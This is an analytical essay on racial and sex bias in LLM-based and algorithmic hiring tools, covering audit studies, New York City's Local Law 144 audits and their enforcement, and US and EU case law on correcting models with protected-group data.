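Economists first used name swaps to test human recruiters. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two well-known American experiments. In the first, published in 2004, invented applicants with names typical of white Americans received 50% more calls from employers in Boston and Chicago than those with names typical of Black Americans. In the second, published in 2022, economists sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in the same direction.

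Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested language models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, an early and widely cited study. They treated screening as a search problem. Three models converted each CV and job description into a list of numbers, and the CVs whose numbers were closest to those of the job description ranked highest. They added names to more than 500 real CVs and ranked the CVs for nine occupations. White-associated names did significantly better in 85% of the statistical tests, and female-associated names did so in only 11%. Wilson and Caliskan reported that Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of cases. These are percentages of tests rather than applicants, so they don't show how much a name lowered anyone's chances. The models also measured only how similar two texts were, which is a different task from writing an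 assessment of a candidate.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then very widely used, score about 361,000 invented CVs out of 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. Because they assigned names, experience, education and skills at random, differences in average scores between groups had to come from the names. On average, CVs with white women's names scored 0.22 points higher than those with white men's names, while those with Black women's names scored 0.38 higher and those with Black men's names 0.30 lower.

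Such small differences can still matter near a cut-off. If an employer accepted everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of candidates would pass. The pass rate would be 1.4 percentage points lower for Black men than for comparable white men, and 1.7 points higher for Black women. Overall, Black and white candidates' average marks differ by only 0.07 points, because the higher marks for Black women offset the lower marks for Black men. The study covers one model at one time, and its standardised CVs are simpler than real ones.

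For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a CV and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and removed other clues, such as a mention of a husband. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated each version from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

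The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers told the model to follow EEOC guidelines, and when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. Gaebler and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other jobs.

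### Realistic instructions and newer models

A model that looks unbiased in a simple test may show bias in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with simple tests in which models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little bias when told not to discriminate. They kept those warnings but added details that an employer might supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. Any gap favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

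Karvonen and Marks found that models could still be biased when CVs had no names. They added membership of a college alumni group to anonymous CVs, and the models treated candidates differently depending on whether the college was historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). Because a college may also signal prestige or region, the researchers tested whether race mattered. They used texts unrelated to the CVs to find a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished Black from white people, then set that pattern to a neutral midpoint. This shrank the gap between the colleges considerably. Across all their tests, applying the same method to race and sex kept gaps below 2.5%. An employer can use it only with access to the model's internal workings, which companies that rent a commercial model usually lack.

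When the models wrote out their reasoning, they gave neutral-sounding justifications for biased decisions. An employer could present such a text as its legitimate reason for rejecting an applicant, and the applicant might need to have the same CV tested under a different name to show that the reason was incomplete. The study's main limitation is that all its real CVs came from information technology.

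Gao and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison. They tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for 6,006 real entry-level vacancies. The two candidates in a pair differed only in name, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs only the candidate with the white-associated name got a "yes", and in 443 only the other one did. The gap is therefore

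$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.1\%$$

If the names made no difference on average, the 1,396 split pairs should divide about equally. Chance would almost never divide them so unevenly.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-associated names. Nine favoured Black-associated names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, though two of these results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.9 points, but ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women. The largest gap was 5.8 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

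A model that favours a group on average can still disfavour individual members of it. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that most favoured Black-associated names, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs. Its gap of 3.0 points implies that the Black-named candidate got the better answer in about 2,180 of these pairs and the worse answer in about 1,460. Under *Bostock*, the model's average would not defeat a claim by one of those 1,460 candidates. But some of the differences may have nothing to do with race, because a small change in wording can change a borderline answer. An investigator could estimate how many by swapping one white-associated name for another.

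The researchers used short structured profiles for the candidates and switched off reasoning in the newer OpenAI models. Given Karvonen and Marks's results, a model that showed no gap in this test might still show one under an employer's longer instructions.

The wording of the advertisement can matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six freely downloadable models play job seekers of stated race and sex and rate their interest in a vacancy from 1 to 10. When the advertisement contained coded exclusionary language, the Black personas gave the lowest average ratings, at 6.8 for both women and men. Women's and men's averages differed by at most 0.16 points within any racial group. Simulated job seekers are weak evidence of how real ones would react, and stating a person's race outright is a cruder signal than a name.

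### Why the studies disagree

Wilson and Caliskan found that models mostly favoured white-associated names, while Gao and colleagues found the opposite for most recent models. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers caused the reversal. The further training that follows a model's training on general text may have overcorrected a bias in that text before later versions moved towards neutrality. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one of their models dates from 2023. Other researchers got different results from versions of that same model:

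| Study of GPT-3.5 | Task | Result by race | Result by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Mark an invented CV out of 100 | Black men below white men; Black women above them | Women higher |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate a real teaching application from 1 to 5 | Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally higher | Women higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Answer "yes" or "no" to a short profile | White candidates higher | Men higher |

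Part of the disagreement may come from differences between versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI updated several times. The tasks and the candidates also differed. To isolate the effect of context, Karvonen and Marks kept the models the same and added details about the employer, which increased the racial gap from almost nothing to as much as 11%. That is about twice the difference between the most pro-white and the most pro-Black model in Gao and colleagues' test.

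Results also depend on which CVs researchers compare. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named CVs with an otherwise identical nameless one. Some models scored the named CVs lower and others scored them higher. One Gemini model marked down an underqualified candidate under Black, Hispanic and white names alike, so a tester who had compared only the Black-named CV with the nameless one would have mistaken this for racial bias. Occupation matters as well. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o favoured Asian candidates, particularly in information technology and business development, while Llama 3.3 70B marked them down, particularly in finance.

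A published study is weak evidence about a particular employer's tool. An applicant needs a test of the same version of the model, with the employer's own instructions, for the job she wanted. In Europe, the test would also need different names, because researchers chose most of the names in these studies for what they signal to Americans. Under *Ames*, the standard of proof in the US is the same whichever group the tool disfavors.

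### When a recruiter has the last word

Employers often say that software only recommends and a person decides. Kyra Wilson and her co-authors tested how well this protects against biased recommendations in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with advice from a simulated AI that favoured a particular racial group. People selected the groups at equal rates when they had no AI advice, but chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time when the advice was biased.

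The 90% is a maximum, and the participants were not filling real vacancies. Still, the experiment undermines the argument that a human decision breaks the causal link between a biased score and a rejection. An applicant in a disparate impact case can also use it to argue that the recommendation itself changed who got through.

### Selection rates among real applicants

A name swap misses the effect of other proxies, such as dialect. Only the results for real applicants will reveal the total effect.

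Gaebler and colleagues used GPT-3.5's ratings to calculate pass rates for the 801 Texas applicants. If the district had accepted only applicants rated 5, Black and Hispanic applicants would have passed more often than white ones. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants would have passed more often, and with a cut-off of 3 the rates were nearly equal. The sample is too small for precise estimates, and the district was not known to use algorithms to evaluate applicants. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues barely changed the ratios between the groups' pass rates. The researchers could still predict race and sex quite accurately from the redacted text.

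Evidence from tools in use is scarce because vendors control the data. In 2020, Manish Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the public claims of 18 vendors. According to the summary in *Applied and Filtered* (2026), the vendors differed widely in how they validated their tools and how much attention they gave to adverse impact.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The vendor pymetrics gave the records to the Stanford-led team under an agreement that did not let the company edit or veto the research.

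Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and the researchers believe that employers very probably rejected these applications without further consideration.

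Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Because pooling can hide gaps in individual jobs, the researchers analysed each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after allowing for the false positives that come from testing hundreds of positions.

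| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Further applications recommended if rates had been equal there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The affected positions were a small minority, but they attracted many applications. About a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to positions where the tool had an adverse impact on Black candidates. This happened even though the games contain no names or CVs and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. The company's researchers had earlier published reassuring figures, but these were based on pooled results.

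These figures are strong evidence for the first step of a disparate impact claim, because US law applies that step to the particular job and, under *Teal*, to each stage of selection. They don't prove that any employer broke the law, because the researchers could not tell whether the recommended applicants would have done the job better or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. Only about 40% of applicants had stated their race, which also kept many positions out of the analysis. The results come from one vendor's assessment games, so they may not apply to software that reads CVs.

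The same data help to answer a question raised by Hellman and Creel, who is also a co-author of the paper, about people whom a shared system rejects everywhere. Among applicants to four pymetrics positions, 10% were rejected for all four. If the models had decided independently at the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been (0.418⁴). The difference is partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so similar models kept judging the same performance. In the 2022 experiment with invented CVs, by contrast, rejection everywhere was about as common as would be expected if decisions were independent.

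When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models for the researchers, even the least successful applicant passed 52 of them. But in a simulation of realistic job searches, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

### What New York's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

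The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool selects applicants, the auditor compares selection rates. If it only scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This second measure can miss large differences at the employer's actual cut-off. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, but 10% of men and 5% of women reach the cut-off. The audit would report a ratio of 1.00, while the ratio at the cut-off would be 0.50.

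The audit does not cover age, disability, or whether the tool predicts performance. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and they may pool data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues read the city's official example as merging all positions. The pymetrics figures, with their lowest pooled ratio of 0.90, would look unremarkable in such an audit.

The law also sets no limit on the disparity. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.50 and continue to use the tool, although the published figure could help someone who sues under Title VII. That risk gives employers a reason to withhold bad results, and the law's narrow coverage makes this easier. It covers a tool only if the tool's output is the only factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion, so it may cover one company but not another that uses identical software.

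In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers complied with the law. In late 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer that posted no audit might not use a tool the law covers. They call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

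The reports the students found were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers withheld worse results. In a companion study, auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure because each audit contains many ratios and counts here if even one is low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none by sex alone.

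About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data instead of records from actual use, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those people out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *a* members of a group applied, *s* of them passed and *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

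$$\frac{s}{a+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

A group's selection rate is at its lower limit if all the applicants whose group is unknown belong to it and failed, and at its upper limit if they all belong to it and passed. Suppose that 50 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants passed, and that 50 more applicants did not state their race. The reported ratio is 1.00, but the Black selection rate could be as low as 50/150, or 33%, which would make the ratio 0.67.

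On this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the people who didn't state their race are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these people had the same racial mix as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. An employer that cites such an audit in its defence is therefore likely to be asked about the people the audit left out.

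### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 largely by responding to complaints, but applicants can seldom complain about a tool they don't know exists. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and that 75% of test calls about the law went to the wrong place.

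The department had also checked 32 companies' compliance itself and found one problem, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 possible violations. In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. A search of company websites is least likely to catch these employers.

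The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts bias audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

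## May an employer use race or sex to correct a model?

An employer that wants to close a gap between men and women in its tool's results usually has to use data on applicants' sex, but both US and EU law generally forbid employers to base decisions on sex. How serious this conflict is depends on when and why the employer uses the data.

### Five ways to use the data

Take the earlier tool that passes 150 of 600 men (25%) and 70 of 400 women (17.5%). The employer could use data on sex in five ways:

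| Step | What the employer does | Does an applicant's own sex affect her result? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Compares the pass rates of men and women | No |
| Choosing a model | Trains several models and prefers one with a smaller gap | No |
| Changing the training | Edits the past cases, or penalises the gap during training | No |
| Adding an input | Tells the model each applicant's sex | Yes |
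| Separate cut-offs | Passes men and women at different scores | Yes |

Measuring the gap between groups doesn't change anyone's result, and employers can generally do it safely. Even after the policy changes of 2026, the law firm Venable's guide *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* distinguishes monitoring workforce data from reserving opportunities for particular groups.

Developers can change the training in two main ways. They can edit the past cases, for example by relabelling some rejected women as hired. Or they can add a penalty to the error that training minimises:

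$$\min_{h}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\mu\,\big|\bar h_{\text{men}}-\bar h_{\text{women}}\big|$$

Training minimizes the ordinary training error plus *μ* times the difference between men's and women's average scores, where *μ* is a weight the developer chooses. If *μ* is zero, the gap has no effect on training. As *μ* grows, training allows more errors to make the average scores more equal. The developer needs to know the sex of the people in the training data, but the finished model never receives a new applicant's sex.

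### Separate cut-offs

Suppose the tool's cut-off is 0.60 and 30 women score between 0.55 and 0.60. If the employer lowers the cut-off to 0.55 for women only, 100 of the 400 women (25%) pass, the same rate as for men.

Every man who passed before still passes. But a man who scores 0.57 fails while a woman with the same score passes, so sex is a but-for cause of his rejection under *Bostock*. If the employer could interview only 220 people, the number that passed originally, equal pass rates would mean interviewing 132 men and 88 women, and 18 men would lose their places to women.

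Since 1991, the U.S. Code has forbidden employers to change applicants' results on employment tests, or to "use different cutoff scores" for them, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In the 1980s, public employment offices had ranked people who took a federal aptitude test only against others of their own racial group, a practice known as race norming. An employer can't avoid the ban by keeping one cut-off and adding 0.05 to every woman's score, because the same women pass as if the cut-off for women were lowered by 0.05, and the statute covers both methods.

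Title VII doesn't define "test", so an employer might argue that CV-reading software isn't one. Winning that argument would gain the employer little, because the man who scored 0.57 could still bring an ordinary disparate treatment claim.

The ban does not mention age or disability. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the federal age discrimination statute does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, people without disabilities cannot sue an employer for favouring disabled applicants. An employer therefore has much more freedom under federal law to correct a model that marks down older or disabled people.

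### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

The leading case on other corrections is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had held exams for promotion to captain and lieutenant in its fire department. On the captain exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant exam, 58.1% of white, 31.6% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed. The city could not have considered any Black candidate for the posts then vacant under its rules for choosing among the top scorers.

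The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, sued for disparate treatment, and five of the nine justices ruled for them. The majority held that the city had acted because of race, however good its aim, since it had rejected the results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white".

The firefighters wanted the Court to rule that an employer may never discriminate to avoid a disparate impact, or may do so only if it would actually have broken the law otherwise. The city thought an honest belief that it would break the law should be enough. The majority chose a standard between these, requiring the employer to have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it did not act.

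A large gap in pass rates alone doesn't meet this standard, because the employer can still win by justifying its test. New Haven needed strong evidence that its exams were not job related, or that it was refusing an equally valid alternative with less impact, and it had neither. The company that wrote the exams had analysed the jobs in detail. The city suggested giving the written part 30% of the marks instead of 60%, but could not show that this would identify good officers equally well. It also suggested rounding the scores so that more people tied for the top places. The majority said that adopting the new rounding after seeing the results, to make minority scores look higher, would have broken the ban on adjusting scores.

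Suppose the retail chain scores 2,000 applicants with model A, sees an impact ratio of 0.70 and discards the shortlist to get more women. Its position would resemble New Haven's. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *United States v. Brennan*, a 2011 federal appeals decision that applied *Ricci*'s logic to sex. The chain would have a stronger case if it could show that model B is equally accurate and has a ratio of 0.85, because that is evidence of an equally valid alternative, which New Haven lacked. Software makes such alternatives easy to find, so an employer with good test records may meet the *Ricci* standard more easily than a fire department with one written exam. But the employer would need that evidence before it discarded the results.

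### Before anyone applies

*Ricci* concerned firefighters who had already passed an exam, some after months of study. The majority stressed that they could legitimately expect the city not to judge them by race. It also said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it to offer a "fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". The majority described with approval how the company that wrote the exams had deliberately over-represented minority firefighters when it studied the jobs. A developer who collects more training data on women does something similar.

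In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), Pauline Kim relied on this distinction to argue that *Ricci* does not prevent an employer from checking a model for bias and revising it for future applicants. Nobody has earned a place under a model that the employer has not yet used, and job seekers do not study for a particular set of weights. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent went further and argued that employers may build a race-conscious fairness constraint into training, despite both *Ricci* and the ban on adjusting scores.

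Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) makes the boldest of these arguments. It argues that using race inside a model is not always disparate treatment, for instance when race only helps to determine which other facts are informative. Suppose career breaks predict poor performance among men but not among women, whose breaks are mostly for childcare. A model that used each applicant's sex could count breaks against men only. This would make the model more accurate and help women, but a man with a break would score lower than an otherwise identical woman. That is hard to reconcile with *Manhart*, which forbade an employer to rely on an accurate generalisation about each sex.

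The Office of Legal Counsel takes the opposite view, even about steps that never use an applicant's own race. It wrote in June 2026 that even neutral actions are intentional discrimination when an employer's purpose is "altering racial balance". On this view, the employer discriminates against members of the group whose share falls. The Office cites Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal in 2024 to review a Virginia high school's admissions policy. A dissent from a refusal to review is weak authority, and the appeals court had upheld the policy.

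The Office has an argument from consistency. Under *Feeney*, a neutral rule is discriminatory if someone chose it because of its effect on a group, as when the retail chain rejects people with career breaks to hire fewer women. If the chain picks model B because it passes more women, and B passes 30 fewer men than A, those men can argue that the chain chose B because of its effect on their sex.

The best answer is that Title VII makes an employer liable for refusing to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that serves its needs, so Congress must have expected some employers to adopt one because it is less discriminatory. It would be odd if the same statute made that adoption illegal. The men also had no prior claim to model A, which the chain had no business reason to prefer. This reasoning is a strong defense of choosing between equally accurate models, but a weaker defense of a developer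 who keeps raising *μ* until women make up half of the shortlist and accepts a worse model as a result. The *Ricci* majority warned employers against pursuing a preferred racial balance, and Title VII provides that nothing in it requires preferential treatment to correct an imbalance.

An employer in the United States is therefore in a stronger legal position if it chooses its model before scoring any real applicants, records the accuracy of the models it compared, and uses the chosen model for every applicant. Firms that hire all year always have applicants under consideration. They can use this month's results to improve next month's model, but should not rescore this month's applicants without the evidence *Ricci* requires.

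### Voluntary plans

The Supreme Court has twice allowed employers to openly favour an under-represented group. *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) concerned an aluminium plant in Louisiana where 5 of the 273 skilled craft workers were Black, although Black people made up 39% of the local workforce. The company and the union reserved half the places in a new training programme for Black employees. The Court upheld the plan, which was temporary and did not require the company to dismiss any white workers. Justice O'Connor later summarised *Weber* as allowing efforts to remedy a "manifest" imbalance in "traditionally segregated job categories".

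*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) extended this to sex and to promotion. No woman held any of the 238 skilled craft posts at Santa Clara County's transport agency. According to the Court's opinion on FindLaw, the agency promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher instead of Paul Johnson under its affirmative action plan. Both were qualified, and Johnson had scored 75 in an interview, while Joyce had scored 73. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the promotion. The plan set aside no posts for women, and the director could have chosen any of seven qualified applicants.

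These cases give little support to a permanent correction in software. A penalty that a vendor builds into every version of its model has no end date, and clients may use the model for jobs that were never segregated. Both decisions also predate the ban on separate cut-offs. Congress provided in 1991 that its amendments would not affect lawful affirmative action, but an employer that relied on *Weber* to set a lower cut-off for women would be doing what that ban forbids. A closer parallel to *Johnson* is a manager who considers sex as one factor when choosing among people who have all passed the same cut-off, under a written plan for a job that has long excluded women.

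Until 2026, the EEOC's 1979 guidelines also protected employers with such plans. An employer could act on a "reasonable" analysis that revealed actual or potential adverse impact, even if it might have been able to defend that impact in court. This test was easier to meet than the strong basis in evidence that *Ricci* later required. Under section 713(b) of Title VII, an employer that followed the guidelines in good faith could use that as a defence.

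The Commission voted on 29 June 2026 to rescind the guidelines. According to the EEOC (2026), they conflicted with the text of Title VII and with later Supreme Court decisions that give every individual the same protection. The rescission took effect on 6 July. The Commission issued it as an interpretive rule, without first inviting public comment (DirectEmployers, 2026). Employers can no longer cite the guidelines to defend decisions made after the rescission, but they may still cite them for earlier decisions.

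The Commission cannot overrule *Weber* or *Johnson*, and Venable advises that both the decisions and their limits still stand. Three weeks before the vote, the Office of Legal Counsel suggested that later cases, including *Ames*, may have undermined both decisions. Only the Supreme Court can settle that question. An employer with a plan like Santa Clara's has the same precedents as before, but no federal agency supports it.

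### A model that cannot see sex

US law thus pushes employers away from separate cut-offs and towards methods that use sex only in training. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) calls these methods "disparate learning processes" and shows that they can produce strange results.

One study simulated 2,000 people in a labour market where employers had hired only on experience. Men averaged 11 years and women 5, so employers had hired far more men. The data also included hair length, which had not affected hiring. Applying a well-known fairness method to these records raised women's hiring rate to 105% of men's. But sex was not an input to the model, so it favoured long hair as a proxy for being female. It rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience, whom employers would previously have hired,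 and accepted some long-haired men with less experience.

The three researchers admit that few employers would feed hair length into a model, and they therefore repeated the test on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme at a large American university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers simulated past bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. A model given the other details of one man and one woman could tell which was which only 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The fairness method still used the weak hints of sex in those details, such as country of origin and field of interest. It changed 43 students in the test data from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other details looked more typical of men.

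The alternative they favour is to estimate each person's chance of success as accurately as possible and then set a cut-off for each group. If *p*(*x*, *z*) is that chance for someone with details *x* in group *z*, the rule is

$$\text{pass if } \; p(x,z) \ge t_z$$

They proved that among all rules with a given pass rate for each group, separate cut-offs make the fewest errors. This approach takes the strongest candidates within each group, so no woman loses her place because she resembles a man. In the admissions data, the fairness method raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 0.71 to 0.78, its limit. Separate cut-offs achieved a slightly higher ratio at the same accuracy, and raised it to about 1.00 when accuracy was allowed to fall by less than one more percentage point.

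The proof assumes the developer knows everyone's true chance of success, which Lipton and colleagues acknowledge is hard to estimate from biased or unrepresentative records. Still, the result is legally awkward because the women in their examples fare better under the method Congress banned than under the one the design-stage argument supports.

They also question whether withholding sex from a model should make a legal difference. If the other inputs reveal sex completely, a powerful enough model can infer it and apply separate standards to men and women. They argue that such a model should be no less suspect than one that uses sex openly. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that a method of this kind may worsen the injustice it was meant to correct once people respond to it.

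An employer can limit the problem by removing inputs unrelated to the job before it trains a fairer model. It can also check which applicants gained or lost places because of the correction. The correction is easier to defend if the women who gained places are well qualified and the women who lost them were close to the cut-off than if an experienced woman lost her place to a man because his hair was longer.

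### Positive action in the EU

EU law has no equivalent of the 1991 ban on adjusting scores. The directives let Member States keep or adopt positive action, meaning measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. An employer that wants to favour a group must therefore first check what its own country permits. The CJEU treats positive action as an exception to each person's right to equal treatment and interprets it strictly. Poe recounts the main cases, all of which concern sex.

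In *Kalanke* (1995), Eckhard Kalanke and Ms Glissmann were shortlisted to run a section of the Bremen parks department. The authorities found them equally qualified, and a Bremen law gave priority to an equally qualified woman wherever women were under-represented. The court held that a rule giving women "absolute and unconditional" priority went too far because it replaced equal opportunity with the equal result that such opportunity was supposed to bring about.

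Two years later, in *Marschall* (1997), the court accepted a softer rule. Hellmut Marschall, a German teacher, had lost a promotion under a law that also preferred equally qualified women, unless something about an individual man tilted the balance in his favour. The court observed that employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women because of stereotypes, so equal qualifications do not guarantee equal chances. It held that the preference was lawful if the employer assessed every candidate objectively and a man could overcome the preference on criteria that did not themselves discriminate against women.

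In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the candidates were not equally qualified. The University of Gothenburg's selection board ranked Leif Anderson above Elisabet Fogelqvist for a professorship, but the rector appointed Fogelqvist under a Swedish rule. The rule required the university to prefer a sufficiently qualified woman unless the difference in merit was so great that appointing her would not be objective. The CJEU held that EU law did not allow such a rule, even for a limited number of posts.

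How these cases apply to women with scores of 0.55 to 0.60 depends on how precise the tool is. If it is precise, a woman with 0.57 is less qualified than a man with 0.62, and preferring her looks like *Abrahamsson*. If a difference of 0.05 is mostly noise, the two may be equally qualified for practical purposes. The preference would then be closer to *Marschall*, but only if a person reviewed each case and could decide for the man.

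The court has been more permissive about earlier stages of a career. In *Badeck* (2000), it allowed a German state to reserve training places for women and to guarantee interviews to qualified women in fields where they were under-represented. An interview gives a candidate an opportunity rather than the job. Since most screening tools determine who gets an interview, *Badeck* may be the most useful precedent for an employer that wants to correct such a tool. However, the women had to meet all the conditions for the post, so the employer would have to show that a candidate who scores 0.55 is qualified.

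### Do fairness methods breach EU law?

Poe argues that many of the corrections vendors now sell are unlawful positive discrimination and a "high-tech evasion" of settled case law. If a developer forces equal pass rates although one group has more qualified applicants, the model systematically overvalues some people's qualifications and undervalues others'. Whether the developer edits the data, changes the objective or adjusts the final scores makes no legal difference. Unlike the rule in *Marschall*, the preference these corrections create is automatic, it applies even when candidates are not equally qualified, and nobody can override it.

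This argument is persuasive against separate cut-offs and fixed bonuses, at least where the tool makes the final choice, but it is weaker against other methods.

Poe's argument assumes that the records measure qualifications correctly. The supervisors described earlier recognised all 60 good male managers but only 40 of the 60 good women. A developer who corrects those ratings makes the assessment more objective, as *Marschall* requires. Poe's argument applies fully only to the gap that remains after such errors are corrected, and employers often can't tell how large that gap is.

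Poe counts the voluntary removal ("pruning") of neutral criteria with unequal effects among the milder measures that EU law permits. If the retail chain drops career breaks from its model, it stops using a criterion that probably discriminated indirectly against women, and no man has a right to benefit from that criterion. Much the same applies to choosing model B over an equally accurate model A, since EU law allows a practice with unequal effects only if it is necessary.

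Weerts and colleagues, who published shortly before Poe, see the law's purpose differently. They describe the ban on indirect discrimination as protecting substantive equality, and think it obliges decision-makers, to some extent, to take account of an unjust status quo. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell criticised fairness measures that accept existing inequalities as their baseline, and preferred measures that do not. Neither work answers *Kalanke* directly. A duty to avoid criteria that needlessly exclude women does not permit an employer to prefer a less qualified woman.

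In his boldest claim, Poe says he thinks measures other than equal pass rates, such as sufficiency, are probably just as unlawful. Sufficiency requires a given score to mean the same thing for each group, so that 60% of women and 60% of men who score 0.60 turn out to be good managers. But an accurate model often comes close to sufficiency without any correction, and a developer who checks for it favors nobody. The objection should depend on what the developer does to the scores rather than on which measure the developer uses.

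The CJEU has not ruled on a corrected model. It has never applied these positive action cases to ethnic origin or disability, and Poe notes that scholars disagree about whether it would treat those grounds the same way.

### Data on ethnicity and health

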